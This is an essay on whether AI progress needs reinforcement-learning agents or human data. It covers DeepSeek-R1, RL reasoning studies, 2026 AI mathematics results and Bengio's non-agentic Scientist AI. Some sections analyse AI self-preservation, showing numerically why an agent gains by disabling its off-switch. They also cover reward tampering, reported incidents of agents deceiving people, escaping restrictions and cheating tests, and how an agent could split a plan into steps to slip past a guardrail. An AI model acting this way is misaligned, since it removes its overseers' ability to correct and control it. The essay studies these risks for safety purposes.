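Patel thought that children begin by imitating, for example by trying to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton said "No, of course not", because he sees babies waving their hands and moving their eyes with no examples to copy. He said that psychologists recognise no basic learning process called imitation, and that school is too recent and too specific to humans to base a theory on. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

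Patel countered with the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a detail. Sutton agreed with this account but called it a small thing on top of trial and error.

Sutton and Patel were partly using one word for two things. A child who hears someone say "Paris" knows what sound to aim for, but not how to move her tongue to make it. Javed added in the Sequoia Capital podcast that copying another person's movements exactly would produce the wrong sound, because the child's mouth is a different shape. So she learns the movements by trial and error, as Sutton says, and takes the target from other people, as Patel says. Sutton overstated his claim about psychology. In Albert Bandura's 1961 experiments,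 for instance, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll were more likely to attack it themselves.

The dispute has less bearing on AI than either of them suggested. A language model outputs text and has no tongue to control, so it can copy a sentence exactly and doesn't have the problem that forces a child to experiment. Robots do have this problem, which may be why Sutton's examples persuade people most when they are about bodies.

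Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, took a position between the two. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn from labelled examples of what to do, since nobody trains an animal by operating its limbs by remote control. He also agreed that language models don't fully follow "The Bitter Lesson", because people write the text, select the examples and tune the practice tasks.

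But Karpathy denied that animals start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born, which it couldn't do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already set up its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on text from the internet instead, and Karpathy called this pretraining "our crappy evolution". He compared the resulting systems to ghosts rather than animals, because they are imperfect copies of what people have written. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying, later that month, that developers should try to make the ghosts a bit more like animals over time.

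Sutton can reply to the zebra example that evolution did not imitate anyone either. Zebras that ran badly got eaten, so a foal's inborn skill comes from tests in the real world, while a language model's comes from what people chose to write down. That is a real difference in quality, but it doesn't refute Karpathy's practical point that a network with billions of weights needs some way to get started, and text is the one developers have.

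By 2026 Sutton was describing language models more generously. He told Sequoia Capital that they were an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and that language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He now thinks they both confirm and violate "The Bitter Lesson". They confirmed it by turning enormous amounts of computation into ability, but he expects them to become an example of relying too much on human knowledge once the internet's data runs out. But in Shanghai that July, 金 reports, he said that learning from human data had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge.

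### DeepSeek-R1

Researchers can test part of this by adding reinforcement learning to a model trained on text and seeing what changes. The best-documented case is R1, a set of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the training.

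Their first model, R1-Zero, began as an ordinary pretrained model. Developers would normally have shown it examples of good human reasoning next, but Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the required format. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all.

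Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it got 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a solution.

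R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers therefore started again for the finished R1, training it first on a few thousand examples of readable, human-like reasoning, then with RL, then on more examples, and finally with RL again. The table shows the percentage each version got right on two mathematics competitions and on a test of following instructions.

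| Version | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: no human-like examples | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| After the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

These results give both sides some support. The human-like examples made the model much worse at mathematics, and its score on the Chinese olympiad never fully recovered, roughly as Sutton would predict. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of examples. But the same examples made the model far better at following instructions.

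R1-Zero is not equivalent to AlphaGo Zero, despite its name. It used no specially prepared examples of reasoning, but it had already been trained on a large part of the internet, which is full of worked solutions, and it got 15.6% right before any RL. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have a lot of potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring it out. For tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, they trained with a learned reward for only a few hundred steps, because longer training tended to produce reward hacking.

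### What reinforcement learning adds

"Bring out" suggests that the ability was already there. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at two Chinese universities tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, a measure in which a model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right.

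Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the original model averages 6% and the trained model 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of failing the second every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. The trained model still solves only the first, so RL has made the model more reliable on that problem but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

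Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more at 128 attempts. The researchers checked the original models' solutions to the hardest problems for lucky guesses, and found at least one properly reasoned solution to most of these problems. Six RL algorithms gave nearly the same result. In these experiments, RL did not expand what a model could solve, but training it to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did.

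That looks bad for the RL camp, but Yue and colleagues suggested that current methods explore too little, and that models may need long interactions with an environment to get really new experience. Sutton might like that conclusion. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

RL can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can get around this limit. As proof, it sensibly requires the trained model to solve problems that the original can't solve even with the same large number of attempts.

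*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how that could happen. RL can make a model more reliable at simple steps it already gets right sometimes, and the model can then complete long chains of them. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts (0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006). If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time, without having learned any new steps.

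*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) says the question is still debated and cites a finding that making a model start its answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL. Its own answer, in its subtitle, is that RL contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a 37th move that the expert commentators were sure was a mistake. The move later proved to be a key to winning the game, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. A program that only imitated people would therefore have had a 2.5% chance of playing it at least once in 256 tries, and a 95% chance in 30,000. Whether the move counts as beyond the imitator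 thus depends on how many tries are allowed. Few Go players would call the move unoriginal just because an imitator could eventually play it. The imitator would still have had no way to identify this unlikely move as a good one.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics a proof checker supplies that knowledge, and in 2026 the claim about new knowledge faced a much harder test than a school competition. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the approach at first, but has said that Claude was far ahead by the end.

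This was the most famous of many results. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the 33 years up to 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human ones.

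Sutton was wrong if he meant in Shanghai that systems built on human text can only repeat what people know, because no human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Silver and Sutton's more careful claim, that imitation *by itself* can't go beyond its source, still stands, because developers also train such models with RL, and a checker like Lean can give a model feedback on which of its steps fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how much of the training behind these results was pretraining and how much was RL, so outsiders can't say whether RL was decisive or only made the models more reliable. But no system that started without human text has done anything comparable in mathematics.

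Sutton had already given an answer in September 2025, when Patel brought up olympiad problems. He said that mathematics is different from learning about the physical world. A mathematician works out the consequences of assumptions, which is more like planning, whereas the consequences of an action in the real world have to be learned.

This distinction is fair, and he didn't invent it to explain away the results. But the special case is large, since it also includes theoretical computer science, much of cryptography and a good deal of programming. It is also harder to judge which of the endless steps the rules allow are worth trying than to know the rules, which is why mathematicians had the rules for 167 years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The models got at least their first sense of which steps to try from reading what mathematicians had written.

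Relativity is a case in between. Patel, putting Sutton's view as strongly as he could, supposed that a language model trained only on text from before 1900 would probably not come up with it. Yet much of the evidence was already in print. In 1887 physicists had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory doesn't explain. Einstein needed new ideas more than new experiments. After 2026 it would be rash to assume that a model couldn't find such ideas in old records, though someone would still have had to take the measurements.

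### Whether progress from human data is slowing

In 2025, Silver and Sutton were not alone in thinking that progress from human data was slowing. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever said that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research would follow.

Developers track pretraining by its loss, the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is again the probability given to the right token. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.11. Each further reduction of the same size usually takes more computation than the last. In a typical scaling law, ten times as much computation removes about a tenth of the remaining loss.

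On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included its record of pretraining loss measured on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

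The forecast of a slowdown was therefore wrong for pretraining at OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether it was also wrong about human data. Better algorithms can get more out of the same text, which would fit Sutskever's age of research. Developers can also pretrain on text that models have written. If a model solves a problem by trial and error and its solution goes into the next model's training text, the next model imitates what the first one learned from experience, and Silver and Sutton's eras become hard to separate. OpenAI has not said how much of its data is of this kind. Another weakness of the test is that if AI systems wrote part of the code, a model may find that part easier to predict than human work.

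Sutton is right that people have written only a finite amount of text. But this fact has been a poor guide to when progress would stop, because how much a model can learn from text depends on more than the amount of it.

### A company that uses no human data

Silver is betting that it is better to use no human data at all. Kahn reports that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to build his superlearner at Ineffable Intelligence in London.

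Kahn reports that investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable in April, the largest first funding round ever raised by a European start-up. The British government also took a stake, and its investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is helping start-ups including Ineffable use the country's largest AI supercomputers. Ineffable has not announced any results yet, so the funding reflects confidence in Silver's record and in the idea.

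In Kahn's account of the reasoning, the objection to human prejudgement extends to human knowledge. Human judges might have marked down AlphaGo's 37th move in training, so a system that is to surpass people has to discard their knowledge and start from first principles. The example supports only the objection to human judges, because the version of AlphaGo that played the move had first learned from human games and was then rewarded for winning.

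Starting from nothing also raises the problem Karpathy described. In Go, a program that moves at random still wins about half its games against another random program, so it has something to learn from on the first day. But if an untrained language system has to produce one particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of doing so at random is about one in 10⁹⁴, and it would never earn a first reward. A learner without human data therefore needs environments where even clumsy behaviour is sometimes rewarded, and a path from those to the problems people care about. Babies have such a path, but they also have the benefit of evolution and help from adults.

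Silver's new colleague Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, has worked on making the learning itself less dependent on people. He led the DeepMind study of DiscoRL, which Silver co-authored and *Nature* published in 2025 as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. People normally design the rule by which an agent learns, such as the temporal-difference update. Oh and colleagues had a second network produce the rule instead. Many agents learned with this rule in a large number of environments, and the method kept adjusting the second network so that the agents would collect more reward.

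The resulting rule beat every existing rule on the standard set of Atari games, and it outperformed several leading algorithms on difficult tests that weren't used to discover it. This is good evidence for Sutton's view that general methods end up replacing human design, here in a part of the field where he did much of the design work himself. It is weaker evidence on whether an agent can do without human knowledge of the world, because people still built the games and decided what would score.

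## 2025 and 2026: the proposal to forgo autonomous agents and the reply from reinforcement learning

Silver and Oh are trying to build an agent that needs no human data. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes nearly the reverse, a system that learns from what people have recorded but isn't an agent. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to develop the idea.

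A few months earlier, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers can separate intelligence from agency, and so get many of the benefits of AI without building systems that pursue goals. They call a non-agentic system of this kind a Scientist AI.

### Why almost any goal leads to self-preservation

An agent cannot work toward its goal once someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are money, knowledge and control over people. Researchers call these instrumental goals because an agent pursues them as a means to something else.

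Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every day it works, and each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Each night there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good. The agent's expected total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. If it disables the switch, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. These sums are the same whether it earns the reward by making paperclips or by finding beds for hospital patients, so giving the agent a kind goal doesn't remove the incentive to disable the switch.

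The incentive depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If a day's delay multiplied the value of a reward by 0.1, the two totals would be 1.10 and 1.11, and the agent would have little reason to bother with the switch. The agent must also know that the switch exists and be able to reach it. The argument therefore applies to capable agents that plan far ahead, the kind Silver and Sutton want to build.

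Bengio and colleagues also worry about reward tampering, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning takes control of its own reward. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish from the trainer. An AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that understood this could try to set that number as high as possible. It would then have to stop people from interfering for as long as it wanted the reward to last.

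They cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, an agent that can tamper with its reward maximises its long-term reward by doing so. The proof applies to an ideal maximiser, and a real network may not be one.

### How a Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals, and "affordances", which are the actions open to a system. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome.

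The design has two components. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories' predictions.

The system has to learn from text without believing everything in it. If Dr Lee has written that a drug works, the training data records as fact only that she wrote it, not that the drug works. Suppose the drug initially has a 50% chance of working. There is a 90% chance that Dr Lee would write this if the drug worked and, because the manufacturer pays her, a 60% chance if it didn't. Her statement should then raise the probability that the drug works from 0.50 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

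Suppose also that patients recover 80% of the time with a drug that works and 50% of the time with one that doesn't. The inference machine would put the next patient's chance of recovery at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. A language model in pretraining instead learns how likely people are to write a particular sentence. The inference machine treats text as evidence about the world, which partly answers Sutton's complaint that human text offers no truth to check against.

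Even a pure predictor could influence what it predicts. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example is a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then makes sure of it by playing badly. A system rewarded for forecasts that came true might learn to do the same. The 2025 paper proposes several precautions:

- Train the system on a fixed set of data, so that it gains nothing by changing the world.
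- Ask what would happen if nobody ever read its answer.
- Give it no memory of earlier questions, so that it can't carry out a plan over time.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to favour simple theories. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the probability of the same theory without one.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objected that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. That is correct, and the paper warns that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer and reporting the result. So whether a system is an agent depends partly on what people connect it to, and anyone with a very good predictor has much of what they need to build an agent.

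### LawZero's safety case

A predictor might also develop a hidden goal by accident during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is very unlikely if the training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens as a result of releasing the system's predictions. This would rule out, for example, training ten versions, releasing them all and keeping the one with the best results. The system may forecast the consequences of its answers, but it is never rewarded for those consequences.

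The argument deals with harms that no single wrong answer could cause. To bring one about, a predictor would have to understate the danger again and again, in a coordinated way. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups according to how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

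probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured R or C. R can be expected to be small because random errors rarely combine into a plot, and C because training gives the system no information about which errors would be harmful. But C could still be large if dangerous predictors shared a feature that training favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such features.

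They say their result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor, and that it can't protect against dangers the data doesn't reveal. They also state what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but don't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

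The safety case gives good reason to think that a predictor without goals is possible. It gives much less evidence that such a predictor could keep up with the best agents. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but people want more from AI than accurate answers to questions.

### Imitation and reward as causes of misbehaviour

By September 2026 there had been several serious incidents in which AI agents deceived people, escaped their restrictions or worked together towards goals nobody had given them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traced this behaviour to the two main stages of training.

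The first is imitation. Models learn from text written by people pursuing their own goals, and that text is full of characters who want to survive and control their circumstances. The second is reinforcement learning. After training, a model keeps behaving as if it could still earn rewards. Flattery is a mild result, since human raters often prefer answers that agree with them to true ones. Bengio thinks another result is that agents cooperate whenever their goals overlap. He expects such behaviour to become more serious as models grow more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

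Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses. The one about RL has better support, because agents that cheat to pass a faulty test are doing what earns reward. The effect of imitation is harder to judge, because Byrnes thinks imitating human text is what makes today's models fairly kind. Bengio and Byrnes could both be right, since people have written about kindness as well as ambition. An agent trained without human data, like the one Silver is planning, would avoid the misbehaviour Bengio attributes to imitation but would be fully exposed to the kind he attributes to RL.

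Some developers have reduced cheating to about 1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests while still using both training stages, which counts against Bengio's conclusion that the training method has to change. However, his forecast is about agents much more capable than the ones tested.

### Intelligence defined as achieving goals

Neither Sutton nor Silver appears to have published a direct reply to the Scientist AI proposal. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* contrasts Sutton's and Bengio's views on how dangerous AI is and who should control it, but not on whether AI needs goals. The reply from reinforcement learning therefore has to be pieced together from what its supporters have said elsewhere.

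The most direct answer came from Yann LeCun, who is outside the reinforcement-learning camp and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. He disagreed with Bengio after an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective" (quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026).

This is true if "objective" means whatever a system's developers train it to do well. In that sense, a Scientist AI's objective is to give accurate probabilities. But a system such as a weather model can be useful without trying to bring anything about.

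Sutton's version of the argument starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which ties it to achieving goals. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that without one "you're just a behaving system". When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a language model's goal, Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

Sutton and Bengio agree that a pure predictor has no goals, but Sutton concludes that it isn't intelligent and Bengio concludes that it is safer. If such a system found a cure for malaria, the cure would be just as useful whether or not the system met McCarthy's definition of intelligence.

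McCarthy's definition also doesn't specify whose goals count. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that an intelligent servant could serve someone else's goals. A predictor that helps chemists achieve their goals might therefore count as intelligent even under that definition.

### Whether discovery requires action

Sutton made a more substantial argument in a talk in June 2026. He divided discovery into variation (trying new things), evaluation (finding out which are good) and selective retention (keeping those). The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* reports his view that generative AI can't evaluate its own results. He illustrated this with an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised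 Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts his main point but argues that his own counterexamples undermine his verdict on language models.

A Scientist AI would not fail Sutton's test in the same way, because it would do all three things: propose theories, score them against the data and give more weight to those that did well. But it couldn't get new data by itself, and existing data is sometimes misleading.

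Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90% in mild cases of a disease and from 20% to 40% in severe ones. A hospital has 50 patients of each kind. Its doctors give the drug to 10 of the mild patients and 40 of the severe ones, because the severe ones need help most. The table shows how many recover.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 9 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
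| Untreated | 28 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The drug helps both mild and severe cases by 20 percentage points, yet the treated patients did worse overall. If the records show how ill each patient was, an analyst can find the benefit by comparing patients who were similarly ill. Without that information, a million more records from hospitals that choose patients for treatment in the same way will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

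An experiment solves the problem. If the doctors toss a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, the treated and untreated groups will each contain about 25 mild and 25 severe cases. About 65% of the treated patients will then recover, compared with about 45% of the untreated ones. Somebody had to act to find this out, so Sutton is right that observation alone is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't follow that the AI has to be the one that acts.

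### Experiments for people to run

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that the system can propose experiments and people can carry them out. The results are then added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

The best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Suppose the hospital's records don't show severity, and a Scientist AI assigns equal probability to two theories. One is that the drug lowers the recovery rate from 60% to 50%. The other is that the drug raises it from 45% to 65%, but doctors gave it to sicker patients. Both fit the records perfectly. The system's uncertainty is one bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin.

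More records of the same kind would remove none of this uncertainty, because both theories predict the same figures. But in a randomised trial, one theory predicts that the treated patients will do 10 points worse and the other predicts 20 points better. With 200 patients in each group, the chance of a result closer to the wrong theory's prediction is about 0.1%, so the trial should remove nearly all of the one bit of uncertainty. A system can make this comparison without having a preference about which theory is true.

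A Scientist AI comes closest to being an agent when it chooses experiments. If it received a reward each time a real experiment reduced its uncertainty, it might come to favour experiments that made the world simpler. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would use simulated results, generated from the system's own theories, to train the part that proposes experiments. A second copy of the system would check the proposals for danger.

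Predictors have already made discoveries this way. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured and then predicted more than 200 million others. It had no goals, yet biologists learned a great deal from its predictions that nobody had known. But it depended on decades of laboratory work, and biologists had chosen which proteins to measure. AlphaFold is a counterexample to the claim that only agents can go beyond human knowledge, but it doesn't show how much faster an agent with its own laboratory would have been.

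### The case that agents will outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that nobody would be content with AI systems that only give advice, which Branwen calls tools. The essay makes two main arguments, one about money and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that a company that requires human approval may lose to one that doesn't, because people slow decisions down and can make them worse. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", human players worked with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through mistakes the programs would not have made.

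Removing people is also risky. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because its software was faulty and people took too long to stop it. A company can decide to take that risk with its own money, but if an agent could harm everyone, competition gives each company too little reason to be careful. Gwern's argument gives strong reason to expect companies to build agents, and Bengio and colleagues also think competition is pushing them to do so. But it is a prediction about what people will choose, and laws can change what is profitable.

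The argument about intelligence is more relevant to Sutton's view. Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. A neural network also does better if it can choose which part of a picture to focus on, which examples to train on, or how much computation to use on a question.

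Most of these choices, such as deciding to look again at the corner of an X-ray, give a system no power over anybody. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper also allows a system to search databases and run simulations, as long as success for the part that chooses between tools means better predictions rather than some effect on the world. Developers could therefore accept much of what Gwern says about learning without building autonomous agents.

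Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

The proof does not account for trust. Suppose a bank lets its auditor trade shares in the companies she audits. She can still do everything an ordinary auditor can, but the bank has less reason to believe her reports. Similarly, an agent's extra options include misleading the people who rely on it.

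### What the world-model theorem proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. The theorem might seem to show that intelligence and agency can't be separated.

Their proof shows how to extract the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, and we want to find out whether it knows this. We ask it to commit to one of two goals for the next ten presses: the door opens more than six times, or it opens six times or fewer. A competent robot will choose "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If we raise the limit to seven, it will choose "seven or fewer", which has a 62% chance. The point where its choice changes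 shows that it expects the door to open about 70% of the time.

If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.71 if the agent can handle only two steps, but by no more than 0.1 if it can handle 51. An agent with half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) must handle 101 steps to guarantee an error of no more than 0.1.

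The proof assumes a world with a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see everything relevant and get from any situation to any other. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't see everything. But Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about how its world works if it cares only about the next step.

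The theorem shows that a general agent must have a world model, but not that anything with a good world model must be an agent. A road map contains the information needed to drive anywhere in a country, but it has no goals. The theorem also does not show that only an agent can *learn* a good model.

Developers already build predictors separately from agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how software environments will respond to an agent's actions. Its developers tried both keeping this model separate from the agent and combining the two. The separate version supports Bengio's idea that prediction can stand alone, but the developers' aim was to make better agents, which shows how easily someone can use a predictor in one.

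### Slower, less capable or impossible

People may mean very different things when they say that AI needs agents. They may mean that without agents progress would be slower, that systems would be less capable, or that some things would be impossible.

The arguments above don't show that any knowledge would be impossible to get. People can run the experiments that a predictor proposes, as in the drug trial. But a predictor can't do a job that consists of acting, such as driving a car through traffic, because connecting it to the steering wheel would make the whole system an agent.

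The claim that predictors would be less capable is much more plausible. An agent like the one in Sutton's OaK design could practise skills that no human would think of asking about, especially physical ones. The major mathematical results of 2026 also came from models that had been through RL, and no pure predictor has produced anything similar. But nobody has trained a Scientist AI at anything like that scale, so the size of the gap is unknown.

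The size of the slowdown would depend on how long each experiment takes compared with the human work around it. The table gives illustrative figures.

| Experiment | Length of the test | Time for a person to approve it | Gain in speed without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 1 year | 1 day | 0.3% |
| New alloy | 1 day | 1 hour | 4% |
| Software test | 1 second | 10 minutes | About 600 times |

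In medicine, then, forgoing agents would cause almost no delay at this stage. In software the delay could be enormous, though there are ways to reduce it. For example, if one ten-minute check covered 600 tests, removing the person who does the check would only double the speed. Forgoing agents would slow AI research heavily, which some people would consider an advantage.

### A ban on agents or limits on their autonomy

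Developers could give up autonomous agents and still use reinforcement learning. AlphaProof chooses actions and gets rewards, so it is an agent. But its only actions are steps in a proof, so preventing an AI from taking over a power station doesn't require banning it.

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests several ways of limiting agents without banning them. Developers can restrict an agent's knowledge to one field, reduce the number of things it can do, or keep its plans short, though each limit also removes something useful. Short plans help in the off-switch example because an agent that hardly values future reward gains almost nothing by staying on.

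Another option is to let an agent act but use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action first. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one reasonable interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. LawZero applies the same idea to the predictor's own answers. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so it refuses to answer.

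A guardrail that checks one action at a time may allow too much risk. If it allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent could take 1,000 actions just under that limit, and the chance of at least one harm would be about 63% if the risks were independent. An agent trying to get past the guardrail could also divide a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless. The guardrail would therefore have to assess the risk of the whole sequence.

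Bengio doesn't want to rule out agents forever. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) presents non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents, and LawZero is already working on agentic versions of its design. Bengio and his colleagues also think people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one.

The dispute about capability matters even to people who would allow agents, because the 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Sutton is right that predictors will fall far behind agents, a Scientist AI could not safely supervise the most powerful agents, and developers who relied on it would have to limit their agents to a level it could still check.
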